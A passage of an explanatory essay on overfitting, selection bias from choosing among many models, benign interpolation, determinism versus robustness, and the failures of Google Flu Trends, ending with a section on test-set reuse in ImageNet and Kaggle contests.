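# Overfitting, model selection by trial and error, and why a deterministic model can still be fragile

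## How models are fitted, chosen and run

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a set of blood-test results, and returns an output, such as a label or a number. An engineer chooses a general form with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a program adjusts them until the function's outputs are close to the known answers for a set of examples. This process is called training, or fitting. A straight line has two parameters and a large neural network can have billions, but both are fitted in broadly the same way.

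People use models to predict answers they do not yet have, so a good fit to old examples matters only as evidence of how the model will do on new ones. That fit can be misleading if the model matched accidents in the examples, if it outscored many other candidates by luck, or if the new inputs differ from the old ones. A model that always returns the same output for the same input can still have these problems, although people can easily mistake that consistency for a sign that the model is reliable.

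### Measured error and true error

Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of drawing general rules from examples, starts from an assumption: old and new examples alike come independently from one probability distribution P over pairs of input and answer. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the standard definitions. The true error of a model f is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong:

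$$L_P(f) = \Pr_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[f(X)\neq Y].$$

The measured error on a sample S of n examples is the share that f gets wrong there:

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{(x,y)\in S : f(x)\neq y\}\bigr|.$$

Where outputs are numbers, the squared difference between prediction and answer takes the place of the count of mistakes.

Nobody can compute the true error, because nobody knows P. If someone fixed the model before looking at S, the measured error is a fair estimate: the two agree on average, and the typical gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If someone fitted the model to S, the estimate is no longer fair, because training lowers the measured error whether or not it lowers the true error. Overfitting means fitting accidents of the data at hand, so that the model performs worse on new data than the fit suggests. Underfitting, the opposite failure, happens when the general form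 is too simple for the pattern, and it gives poor results on old and new data alike. A very flexible form is harder to judge. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains that if a model could have matched any set of answers, a perfect match to the training examples is not enough to conclude that it has found a real pattern.

Practitioners hold some examples back from training. They fit models on training data, compare them on validation data, and measure the chosen model on test data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) write in *Predicting is not Understanding* that people use the validation step to refine the architecture and other settings "by trial and error". Here, selection by trial and error means trying many candidates and keeping the one with the best score, with no separate reason to expect it to work. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*,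 describes a benchmark as a competitive version of this arrangement. Builders may do anything they like with the training set, and their models are ranked by their scores on the test set.

A test set gives the most reliable measure of a model the first time it is used. An engineer who dislikes the result, changes the model and tests it again on the same data has started to use the test set as a guide. Michael Lones, in The Gradient's *Why Doesn't My Model Work?*, counts this among the most common mistakes in the field. Theorists call the outcome adaptive overfitting.

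Holding data back also does not help with distribution shift, because all three parts of the data come from the same source. Distribution shift is a difference between training and use, either in the inputs or in how the inputs relate to the answers. Lones describes Covid models that used chest images. In many of the datasets, most sick patients had been lying down and most healthy ones standing, and many models learned to recognise posture. Posture was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not where people will use the model. Test images from the same collection contain the same coincidence, so the test score cannot reveal the problem.

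### Five points and two curves

Take five observations: (0, 0.1), (1, 0.9), (2, 2.2), (3, 2.8) and (4, 4.1). They come from the rule y = x, plus errors of +0.1, −0.1, +0.2, −0.2 and +0.1. An analyst who sees only the points might fit a straight line by least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. The result is

$$y = 0.04 + 0.99x,$$

which misses the points by about 0.15 in the root-mean-square sense. Another analyst might prefer a fourth-degree polynomial. It has five coefficients, so exactly one such curve passes through all five points:

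$$y = 0.1 - 0.5x + \tfrac{49}{24}x^2 - 0.85x^3 + \tfrac{13}{120}x^4.$$

Its training error is zero. On the data at hand the polynomial wins easily.

At x = 6, the rule gives 6, the line predicts 5.98 and the polynomial predicts 27.4. At x = 7, the polynomial predicts 65.2.

Each prediction is a weighted sum of the five observed values. At x = 6, the line weights them by −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and the polynomial by 5, −24, 45, −40 and 15. Each set of weights adds up to 1, and each would give the rule's value exactly if the observations had no errors. But the polynomial multiplies the errors by up to 45. Here they contribute 0.5 + 2.4 + 9 + 8 + 1.5 = 21.4, which is the difference between the polynomial's prediction of 27.4 and the rule's value of 6. Raising the last observation by 0.1, from 4.1 to 4.2, moves the polynomial's prediction at 6 by 1.5 and the line's by 0.1.

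These errors alternate in sign, which is the worst possible pattern for the polynomial. Independent errors of the same typical size would make its prediction at 6 wrong by about 10, compared with 0.2 for the line.

Between 0 and 4, the polynomial stays within about a third of a unit of y = x. A test set from that range would therefore reveal a modest weakness, but not the error of 21 at x = 6. An error that large requires both an overfitted curve and an input outside the range of the data. Repeating the calculation would not expose the error either, because the polynomial gives 27.4 at x = 6 every time.

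### The best of many guessers

Selecting the best of many models can produce a score above chance even if none of them has been fitted. Suppose a test consists of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and each candidate classifier answers by tossing a fair coin. Every candidate has a true accuracy of 50%, but its test score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25/1000), or about 1.6 percentage points. If we score N such candidates and keep the best, its expected score rises with N, while its true accuracy remains 50%.

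All the candidates are equally good, so the winner's entire excess over 50% is selection bias. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) makes this point for the general case. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average size of the bias as σm_N, where σ is the standard deviation of one score and m_N is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). There is no exact formula for m_N, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it up to N = 200, with 2.508 for N = 100. For larger N, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the good approximation m_N ≈ (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴.

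| Guessers tried | m_N | Expected score of the best | Upper bound on that expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 55.1% | 55.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 56.1% | 56.8% |

The last column uses a simple bound, σ√(2 ln N), on the expected excess. Its derivation is short. Write Z₁, …, Z_N for the amounts by which the scores exceed 50%. For any positive number t,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max Z_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{t\max Z_i}\bigr] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{tZ_i}\bigr] \;\le\; N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

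The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term. The third holds for the normal distribution and for averages of fair coin tosses. Taking logarithms, dividing by t and setting t = √(2 ln N)/σ gives the bound.

The ceiling holds whether or not the candidates are independent, because none of those steps assumes independence. When they are independent, the excess comes close to the ceiling, because each new guesser has a fresh chance of being lucky. Candidates that give nearly the same answers score high or low together, so they offer fewer chances. With N copies of one guesser, the expected excess is zero however large N is. Dependence can also increase the excess, when one candidate tends to do well exactly where another does badly. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent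 and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) proved, without assuming a bell curve, that for a given total variance the largest possible excess under arbitrary dependence is √2 times the largest possible under independence.

The same three researchers measured the effect on real candidates. They ran one language model with 7 billion parameters in eight configurations, varying the randomness of its answers, the presence of worked examples in the prompt and the use of step-by-step reasoning. They then picked the best configuration using questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winning score exceeded the true accuracy of the best configuration by 3.09 points on average. When the 64 questions were divided so that each configuration answered a different eight, the excess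 was 18.87 points. Part of that gap comes from the shorter tests, which make each score about 2.8 times as noisy. But sharing questions also helps, because a hard batch lowers every configuration's score together without changing the ranking.

A configuration can have an inflated score and still be a good choice. With the shared questions, the winning configuration was on average only 0.44 points worse than the best one available. *Decision System Engineering* gives a formula for the general case, in which candidates differ in real quality: the winner's overestimate shrinks to σ√(1−λ) m_N, where λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If true accuracies varied as much as the noise does, λ would be ½, and the best of 1,000 candidates would score about 7.2 points above the average candidate, with half of that lead due to luck. With guessers, λ is zero and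 the whole lead is luck. The winning score alone doesn't distinguish the two situations, but scoring the winner on 1,000 fresh cases does, because a lucky guesser goes back to 50%.

The expected score of the best guesser depends more on the size of the test than on the number of candidates. On a test of 1,000 cases, going from 100 guessers to 10,000 raises that score by only two points. Cutting the test from 1,000 cases to 100 raises the expected score of the best of 1,000 guessers from 55% to about 66%.

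These figures apply only if all the candidates were fixed before anyone saw a score. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), the measured accuracy of k models fixed in advance differs from their true accuracy by an amount on the order of √(ln k/n). When earlier scores guide later models, the bias can reach the order of √(k/n), which grows far faster as k increases. For example, if we score 1,000 of the guessers on the 1,000 cases, discard all that score 50% or less, and let the rest vote on each case, the vote will score about 72% on those same cases, although its true accuracy is still 50%.

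### When a perfect fit does no harm

The polynomial example suggests that a model should never match its training data exactly, and for a long time textbooks taught roughly that. In the classical picture, error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters, falling while the model is too simple and rising once it starts to match noise.

Neural networks, however, can fit their training data almost perfectly and still predict new data well. In a 2017 experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones. Ordinary networks still reached nearly perfect training accuracy, which shows that they can memorise pure noise. With the real labels, the same networks also fitted the training images nearly perfectly, and they did well on new images. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues described how error on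 new data changes as a model grows. It falls, rises to a peak around the size at which the model can just match every training example, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. In 2020 Bartlett and colleagues showed that even linear regression can match noisy data exactly and still predict well, and named this benign overfitting. That name conflicts with a definition of overfitting that includes harm to prediction, and Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation".

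*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces double descent back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

A function can fit all five points exactly and still predict well. One example is the least-squares line with a spike added at each of the five inputs, just tall enough to reach the observation and too narrow to matter anywhere else. This function has zero training error, like the polynomial, and it predicts 5.98 at x = 6. The perfect fit does no damage because the spikes absorb the noise while the line makes the prediction. Bartlett and colleagues found a similar split in their linear models, between a simple component and a spiky one.

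The fourth-degree polynomial has five coefficients, so exactly one version of it fits all five points perfectly, and that curve has to bend sharply to reach them. This is the peak of the double-descent curve, which plots error on new data against the number of parameters. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) sorts overfitting into benign, tempered and catastrophic, and places the catastrophic kind at this peak. A model with more coefficients than points has infinitely many perfect fits. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the result then depends on which one the training procedure picks. In linear models, gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting parameters in small steps that reduce the error) picks the one with the smallest coefficients, provided that it starts near zero. Adding parameters can therefore make the curve smoother, though not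 necessarily better.

Wilson builds an explanation around this choice. Instead of forbidding complicated functions, allow them all and attach a mild preference for simple ones, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. The demonstration uses a polynomial of high degree J with coefficients w₀, …, w_J, fitted by minimising

$$\text{misfit to the data} \;+\; \sum_{j=0}^{J}\gamma^{\,j}\,w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

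The penalty on each term grows with its power of x, so training uses high powers only when lower powers can't fit the data. The model fits a straight line to data that lie on one, whatever the polynomial's maximum degree, but it can also fit pure noise. In Wilson's tests on three problems, a 15th-degree polynomial with such a penalty matched or outperformed both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial at every training set size.

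There is also a theorem behind the argument. Before seeing the data, assign every possible function f a weight π(f), with the weights adding up to no more than 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

$$L_P(f) \;\le\; L_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(f)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

If N candidates get equal weights of 1/N, the first term under the root becomes ln N/(2n), and its square root equals the σ√(2 ln N) of the coin-tossing guessers. Choosing among parameter settings therefore carries the same kind of penalty as choosing among finished models. The penalty depends on how much weight the chosen function had beforehand, not on how many functions were possible. When short descriptions get high weights, a network with millions of parameters can still have a small penalty if its file compresses well. Wilson cites a calculation of this kind that guarantees,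 with 95% probability, an error of at most 16.6% for one such network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the word "simple" in this story. Older theory proved a link between good prediction and the simplicity of a whole class of models. The newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of individual functions, which depends on the language used to describe them. A function with a short description in one code can have a long one in another. The weighted bound holds for any weights, but it is tight only if the functions that fit real data have high weights, and calling the preference Occam's razor does not explain why they should. This objection seems right, but it leaves Wilson's bound intact as a guarantee for a particular trained model. It also leaves open why training on real data so often produces models that have such a guarantee.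 *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) likewise reports that a complete theory is still missing, and that whether overfitting is harmful or benign depends critically on the amount of data and the strength of the signal relative to the noise.

Zero training error doesn't show whether a model will predict new data well, so judging it requires held-out data. Overfitting is "benign" if the model predicts well on new examples from the same distribution P. The model can still fail badly on inputs from elsewhere.

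### Three questions about determinism

A process is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input under the same conditions. In machine learning, the process can be either the finished model or the procedure that made it. In *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) argue that legal scholars have often looked at the finished model, found it repeatable, and overlooked the procedure.

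Retraining usually does not give the same model, because training typically involves chance, for instance in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. An engineer can repeat those choices by fixing the random seed, the number from which the program generates them, but two runs with the same seed may still differ. PyTorch, a popular software library for training, selects the fastest way to do some calculations while it is running, and differences in hardware add further variation. Cooper and colleagues describe an experiment by Qian and colleagues, who repeatedly trained models with the same procedure, data and software seed. Measures of the models' fairness still varied by up to 12.6%, and in some cases one model met a US legal threshold for fairness while another, trained the same way, did not. PyTorch has a deterministic mode that enforces repeatable software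 operations where it can, though this may slow training considerably. Models trained with different seeds can also have equally good test results but behave differently elsewhere, a condition that researchers call underspecification.

A fitted model normally gives the same output each time it receives the same input. Its parameters stop changing when training stops, and what remains is an ordinary mathematical function. Cooper and colleagues use an invented credit-scoring system to show how this differs from variation between training runs. Training the system many times gives each applicant a range of possible scores. Two applicants' ranges may overlap, so that some of the trained models distinguish between them and others do not. Once the lender deploys one of the models, each applicant gets the same score on every request and cannot tell from it that another training run might have produced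 a different one.

A system can give different outputs for the same input even when the fitted model inside it is a deterministic function. The system prepares the input, runs the calculation and returns the result, and it may add variation along the way. Some variation is deliberate. For example, a chatbot commonly picks each next word at random according to the model's probabilities. Other variation is accidental, as when the load on a shared server changes the details of a calculation.

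The fourth-degree polynomial meets all three conditions. Refitting gives the same five coefficients, the fitted curve has one value at x = 6, and any working calculator will return that value, 27.4.

### Two meanings of robustness

Robustness concerns change, and the word means little until someone states which change. Two versions cover most of the research. In the first, the change is a small alteration to a particular input x. A classifier f is stable at x within a distance ε if

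$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon.$$

The double bars stand for a chosen measure of distance, such as the largest change to any single pixel of an image. When outputs are numbers, the condition is instead that f(x′) and f(x) differ by no more than a set tolerance. The polynomial shows that whether this condition holds can depend on x. Moving the input by 0.1 from x = 2 changes the output by about 0.1, but moving it from 6 to 6.1 raises the output by 2.7.

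Under this definition, stability does not depend on whether the output is correct. A classifier that labels every patient healthy is stable at every input, even though it misclassifies every patient who is ill.

In the second version the change is in the population. A model trained on examples from P is robust to a shift towards another distribution Q if its error there stays low:

$$L_Q(f) = \Pr_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\,[f(X)\neq Y] \le \tau,$$

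for some acceptable rate τ. A stronger requirement asks for this under every Q in a stated collection. Teney and colleagues compare models by their performance on such changed data, and treat adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to cause a mistake, as an extreme case. They also draw an uncomfortable consequence for selection. The validation score estimates error under P, and without further assumptions error under P is no guide to which model will do best under Q.

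A classifier can have low error under Q and still be unstable at some points. If a few of the cases drawn from Q lie close to the boundary between two labels, a tiny change to one of them can change the classifier's answer.

A function is deterministic if it gives the same output each time it is run on the same input x. It is stable if its output changes little when x is replaced by a nearby input x′, and robust to shift if it still performs well when the data come from a distribution Q instead of the original distribution P. The polynomial is deterministic but neither stable nor robust to shift. The same was presumably true of the Covid models that recognised posture, which would have repeated their mistakes if run again on the same images.

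A predictor can also be random and robust. Suppose a computer adds a fresh random number between −0.01 and 0.01 to every output of the least-squares line. The predictor now hardly ever gives the same answer twice, yet for any input between 0 and 10 its output stays within 0.07 of the true rule, and moving the input by 0.1 never moves the output by more than 0.12. The polynomial, by contrast, returns 432.6 at x = 10. A predictor with random outputs fails the strict condition f(x′) = f(x) even when x′ = x, so for such predictors one has to allow a tolerance, as here, or apply the condition to the most probable output. Robustness to distribution shift needs no such adjustment. A classifier with a 1% chance of error on every case has a true error of 1% under every distribution, even though nobody can predict which cases it will get wrong.

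## Google Flu Trends: a formula chosen from 50 million search queries

Google Flu Trends was a public service that estimated the level of flu from Google searches. Google launched it for the United States in November 2008, extended it to other countries and closed it in 2015. The official US figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects weekly reports from doctors and publishes the percentage of visits that were for influenza-like illness, defined as a fever with a cough or sore throat. Those figures appeared one to two weeks late, while Google could have a count of the relevant searches ready in about a day.

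*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how a team from Google and the CDC chose searches to track flu. The team tested every common query and kept those with the best scores, without using any knowledge of influenza to choose them.

### Building the formula

The candidates were the 50 million most common US queries from 2003 to 2008. Each was an exact string of words, so "flu indications" and "indications of flu" competed separately. For every query the team computed its share of all searches in a given place and week. The model that linked searches to doctor visits had a single input:

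$$\operatorname{logit} I(t) = \alpha\,\operatorname{logit} Q(t) + \varepsilon, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here I(t) is the share of doctor visits in week t for flu-like illness, Q(t) is the share of searches that were flu-related, α is the coefficient to fit and ε is the error. For small percentages, the logit is almost the same as the logarithm. So if α is close to 1, doubling the share of flu-related searches about doubles the estimate, whatever made people search.

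The team first tried each query alone as Q, with a separate model for each of nine US regions, which made 450 million models. For each region, it had 128 weeks of CDC data from four flu seasons. It split the weeks into four parts, fitted each model on three of them (96 weeks) and measured the correlation between the model's estimates and the CDC figures on the fourth (32 weeks). It did this four times, holding out a different part each time, so every query had 36 correlations, four for each region. The team transformed each correlation r into ½ ln((1+r)/(1−r)), which spreads out values close to 1, and averaged the results to get the query's score.

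The team then summed the shares of the n top-scoring queries to get Q. They tried different values of n and got the best fit on held-out weeks with n = 45. Adding the 81st query, "oscar nominations", made the fit drop steeply. Finally, the team fitted one value of α to all 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions). The estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC figures, ranging from 0.80 to 0.96 across regions.

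### The held-out weeks

The team held out weeks in turn and used them both to rank the 50 million queries and to choose 45 as the number to include in the formula. The held-out weeks therefore served as validation data, and good scores on them are partly luck, like the best score among many people guessing coin tosses.

The team held back 42 later weeks of data, from March 2007 to May 2008, from every earlier step. The average correlation in those weeks was 0.97, and no region fell below 0.92. A formula built on chance matches would have scored close to zero, so this was a real success. But the test covered only one more ordinary winter, so any query that becomes popular every winter could pass it.

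Ginsberg and colleagues hoped to catch a bad method by checking whether the highest-ranked queries looked unrelated to flu. All of the top 45 were related to flu, but 19 of the next 55 were not, and those 19 made up more than half of that group's search volume. One of them was "high school basketball", which ranked in the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with the flu season.

The formula's search queries were less specific to flu than they looked. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) reported in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that 42% of the formula's search volume was about complications such as pneumonia, 16% was about related diseases such as strep throat, and 12% was about antibiotics. Only 8% was about the symptoms of flu itself.

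### The 2009 pandemic

In April 2009 a new strain of influenza, H1N1, reached the United States. It spread in spring and summer, when flu is normally rare, and the formula largely missed it. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, found a correlation of just 0.29 between the formula's estimates and the official figures from late March to early August. Over all the pandemic months of 2009, the estimates were too low by 1.4 percentage points on average, more than five times the formula's average error in the six previous seasons.

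The local results were worse. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared Google's estimates with official data for the whole country, the Mid-Atlantic states and New York City. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits that spring, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%. In all three places, the formula captured only 2% to 3% of the flu-like illness above normal levels during the spring wave.

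Cook and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to searches about flu complications. Relative to the number of doctor visits, people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia less than in earlier seasons. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures closely, so a model using that query alone would have done better than the model that summed 45 queries.

Google replaced the formula in September 2009. The new one used about 160 queries, and searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of their volume. Its estimates for the first wave had a correlation of 0.95 with the official figures, but the training data included that wave, so the correlation doesn't measure how well the formula could forecast. The autumn wave was a fairer test. The national correlation was 0.985, but in New York City the estimates peaked three weeks too early.

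Correlation is a poor measure of success here, because estimates can rise and fall at the right times and still be far too low. For the first wave, Olson and colleagues found that the original formula's estimates explained 91% of the week-to-week variation in the national figures, even though the estimates never rose above the level expected without an epidemic. Cook and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 for nearly the same months, which means the estimates explained about 8% of the variation. They started a month earlier and left out the two weeks with the heaviest news coverage, which presumably explains the difference.

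### Two years of overestimates

The new formula failed in the opposite direction. It overestimated flu-related doctor visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013 (Gigerenzer, 2023, *Psychological AI*). The largest error came in the week of 13 January 2013, when Google's estimate was 10.56% and the CDC figure was 4.52%. Olson and colleagues found that Google's estimated excess for the 2012–13 season was 2.7 times the official excess nationally and 3.0 times in New York City. The national estimates still explained 90% of the weekly variation.

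In *Google Disease Trends* (2013), Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues blamed heavy news coverage of flu, which they argued had led worried people to search for it. The 2009 paper had warned of this, and Google had a filter for it, but the filter removed bursts lasting a few days and the 2012–13 surge lasted all season. The engineers also admitted that they had not refitted the model since 2009 because it had been working well, although Cook and colleagues had described annual updates as the policy in 2011.

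Copeland and colleagues then tested what other models would have estimated for that worst week. Refitting the existing model on data up to 2012 lowered the estimate from 10.56% to 8.21%. Elastic Net, which gives each query its own coefficient and penalises large coefficients, lowered it to 5.82%. That removes nearly four-fifths of the error using the same searches. But the engineers already knew the season's results when they made this comparison, which makes it easier to find a method that works.

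### Overfitting or distribution shift

There are four main explanations for these failures: chance correlations, seasonality, changes in public behaviour and changes to Google's search engine.

Selecting search terms that match the data only by chance is overfitting. Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues (2021), in *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking*, argue that choosing from 50 million terms to fit little more than 1,000 data points was bound to let in false positives. Even 1,000 overstates the evidence, because the points cover the same four flu seasons in nine regions. Their remedy was for trained people to read the queries and keep those that someone with symptoms would plausibly type. This discards searches such as "Obama sore throat" and provides a reason other than the score to expect a query to work, which Google's method lacked. Adding the resulting signal to a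 forecast from past official figures modestly reduced its typical error, from 0.26 to 0.23 percentage points.

Seasonal correlations are harder to classify. A query about basketball is a shortcut, but basketball returns every winter, so a formula that relies on it can keep predicting ordinary winters well. Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, built a model that took 62% of its signal in the winter of 2012–13 from a group of queries around "nba injury report". Its average error that season was only 9.4%. A correlation that holds in new winters isn't an accident of the sample, so overfitting is not quite the right word for it. Relying on it causes errors when flu arrives at another time of year, which is a distribution shift.

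Changes in public behaviour, such as the 2009 drop in searches about complications, are also distribution shift because they alter how searches relate to illness. The official figures changed meaning as well. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic. News coverage can also affect searches. Copeland and colleagues recall that when the *New York Times* printed one of the formula's queries in 2008, searches for it went up at once.

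Google also changed its search results in ways that could increase flu-related searches without more people becoming ill. In June 2011 it announced that its results pages would suggest additional searches, and in February 2012 that they would offer possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from flu, did rise and fall with the formula's errors. This is consistent with Google's changes having contributed to the errors but doesn't prove it, since people worried by the news might make the same searches.

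Lampos and colleagues, two of whom worked on Google's flu team, provide the best evidence on how much each kind of failure mattered. They rebuilt the original method from search logs and refitted it before every season. In 2011–12 this version had an average error of 33%, while Elastic Net had 10% with the same logs. During the worst 21 weeks, about a quarter of the older method's signal came from the query "rsv", the abbreviation for a different respiratory virus. A better method could cope with whatever had changed in people's searches that winter. Lampos and colleagues blame overfitting caused by too little flexibility, which is an odd combination. It seems clearer to say that the selection of queries overfitted and the model couldn't correct it, because it summed the queries into a single input and couldn't give each one its own coefficient.

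Their rebuilt version did well in 2012–13, with an error of 9.5%, slightly better than Elastic Net's 12.1%. That was the worst season for the formula Google was actually running. The two versions used different queries, so they are not strictly comparable, but the contrast makes it hard to blame the news alone. The 2009 failure looks mainly like distribution shift, made worse by queries that had tracked winter illness in general. For 2011 to 2013, the evidence points to both causes, and outsiders cannot separate them properly because Google never published its list of queries.

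### One equation for every winter

Once Google had chosen the queries and fitted α, the formula had no random part. The search counts for the week of 13 January 2013 would always give 10.56%. The formula was also a smooth curve without the instability of the fourth-degree polynomial, so a slightly different share of searches gave a slightly different estimate.

The Google Flu Trends formula failed because the relation between searches and illness had changed. Suppose the same share of searches corresponds to 10% of doctor visits being for flu-like illness in one winter and 4.5% in another. A fixed function of that share must return the same estimate both times, so it is wrong at least once, and no single value of the coefficient α can prevent this. The model needs either new coefficients or another input.

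### Refitting, and the latest official figure

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, used both remedies. Their model, ARGO, estimates the current week from the previous 52 weeks of official figures and 100 search terms:

$$y_t = c + (a_1 y_{t-1} + \cdots + a_{52}\,y_{t-52}) + (b_1 s_{1,t} + \cdots + b_{100}\,s_{100,t}) + \text{error}.$$

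Here y_t is the logit of the official percentage in week t, s_{i,t} is the logarithm of that week's search volume for term i, and c, the a's and the b's are the coefficients to fit. The researchers refitted all the coefficients every week, using only the latest two years of data. Each fit had 153 coefficients and only 104 data points. That is too many coefficients for ordinary least squares, but a penalty on their size set most of them to zero. On average ARGO kept 14 of the 100 search terms. The early list included "basketball standings" and "march vacation", and the model often gave such terms no weight.

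The table shows each method's typical (root-mean-square) error, divided by the error from repeating the previous week's official figure. A value below 1 means the method was more accurate than repeating that figure.

| Period | ARGO | Google Flu Trends | Last three official figures | Google Flu Trends and last three official figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
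| 2010–11 | 0.60 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 2011–12 | 0.81 | 3.02 | 1.05 | 1.38 |
| 2012–13 | 0.69 | 4.45 | 1.19 | 1.28 |
| 2013–14 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2014–15 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Whole period | 0.61 | 2.22 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Google's result for 2009 may overstate its accuracy, because its estimates for those months may come from the revised formula, which Google had fitted to some of the same data. ARGO also had an advantage, because Yang and colleagues designed it after most of these seasons were over, although they gave it only the data available before each week. Still, it performed well with poorer data than Google had. It used public search figures, which were unstable. When the researchers downloaded figures for the same terms on 25 different days in April 2015, the numbers varied. ARGO also overshot in 2012–13, but it missed the peak by one week, while Google Flu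 Trends missed it by about four.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) calls the rule of repeating last week's figure the recency heuristic. Gigerenzer, a co-author, reports that the rule's average error from March 2007 to August 2015 was 9%, against 20% for Google Flu Trends, and that the rule was more accurate in every year. Google does slightly better in the table, where its last two seasons are below 1. This may be partly because Yang's seasons leave out the summer. In a later comparison that Gigerenzer describes, no model beat the rule at forecasting one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network did at three or four.

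The searches still had some value. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, constantly refitted a model on past official figures and found that adding Google's estimates reduced its error by between 16% and 53%, depending on the length of the training period. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, point out that the CDC's first figures for any week are incomplete and later revised, so critics who used the final figures had compared Google with numbers that were not yet available at the time. Outside 2012–13, Google's mean squared error was still 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures. But when Kandula and Shaman corrected each estimate using the previous three weeks of data from both sources, the error fell by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the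 CDC's first figures and would have been available several days sooner.

Gigerenzer attributes the success of the recency rule to its simplicity, which suits conditions that change unexpectedly. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, doubts this and asks whether adaptability is the real reason. The flu results favour Castle. Google's formula had one input and was about as simple as a formula can be, although the search that produced it was enormous. ARGO, with its 153 coefficients, beat the recency rule in every season. The recency rule never changes and is as deterministic as Google's formula, but it adapts because its input is the latest official figure, which already reflects a spring pandemic or a mild winter, and because flu levels usually change gradually from week to week.

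## ImageNet and Kaggle: test sets reused for years

Google's engineers scored 450 million models on the same held-out weeks, but they fixed the list of queries in advance and went through it once. Image-recognition researchers reuse test data in a way that looks riskier, because they test a model, publish the score, and use it to guide the next model. Since 2012, they have compared models on the same 50,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, counted hundreds of published results on those images and thought tuning had probably added thousands more tests. Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, gives teams a score after each entry, and its busiest contests have received tens of thousands of entries.

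### How scores leak the answers

If k models are fixed in advance, the chance that at least one score is badly wrong is at most k times the chance for a single model, which gives an error of order √(ln k/n). This calculation fails when the researcher uses each score to choose the next model, because the list is no longer fixed. A score on a test of n cases can take n + 1 values, and each value might lead the researcher to build a different second model. Mania and colleagues count up to (n+1)^(k−1) possible models by round k. A guarantee has to cover all of them, including those never built, because a different draw of test cases could have led the researcher to one of those instead. Replacing k with (n+1)^(k−1) turns √(ln k/n) into roughly √(k ln n/n).

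That is only an upper limit, but someone who sees only scores can come close to it. Blum and Hardt (2015) show how in *The Ladder*, for a contest with yes-or-no answers. They use the method that worked for the coin-tossing guessers, taking a majority vote among the better half of many random answer sheets. With 1,000 sheets and 1,000 cases, the better half score about 1.3 percentage points above 50% on average, so each sheet is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given case. Among nearly 500 sheets, that adds about 6.3 correct votes per case to an even split, against random variation of about 11 votes. The majority is then right about 72% of the time.

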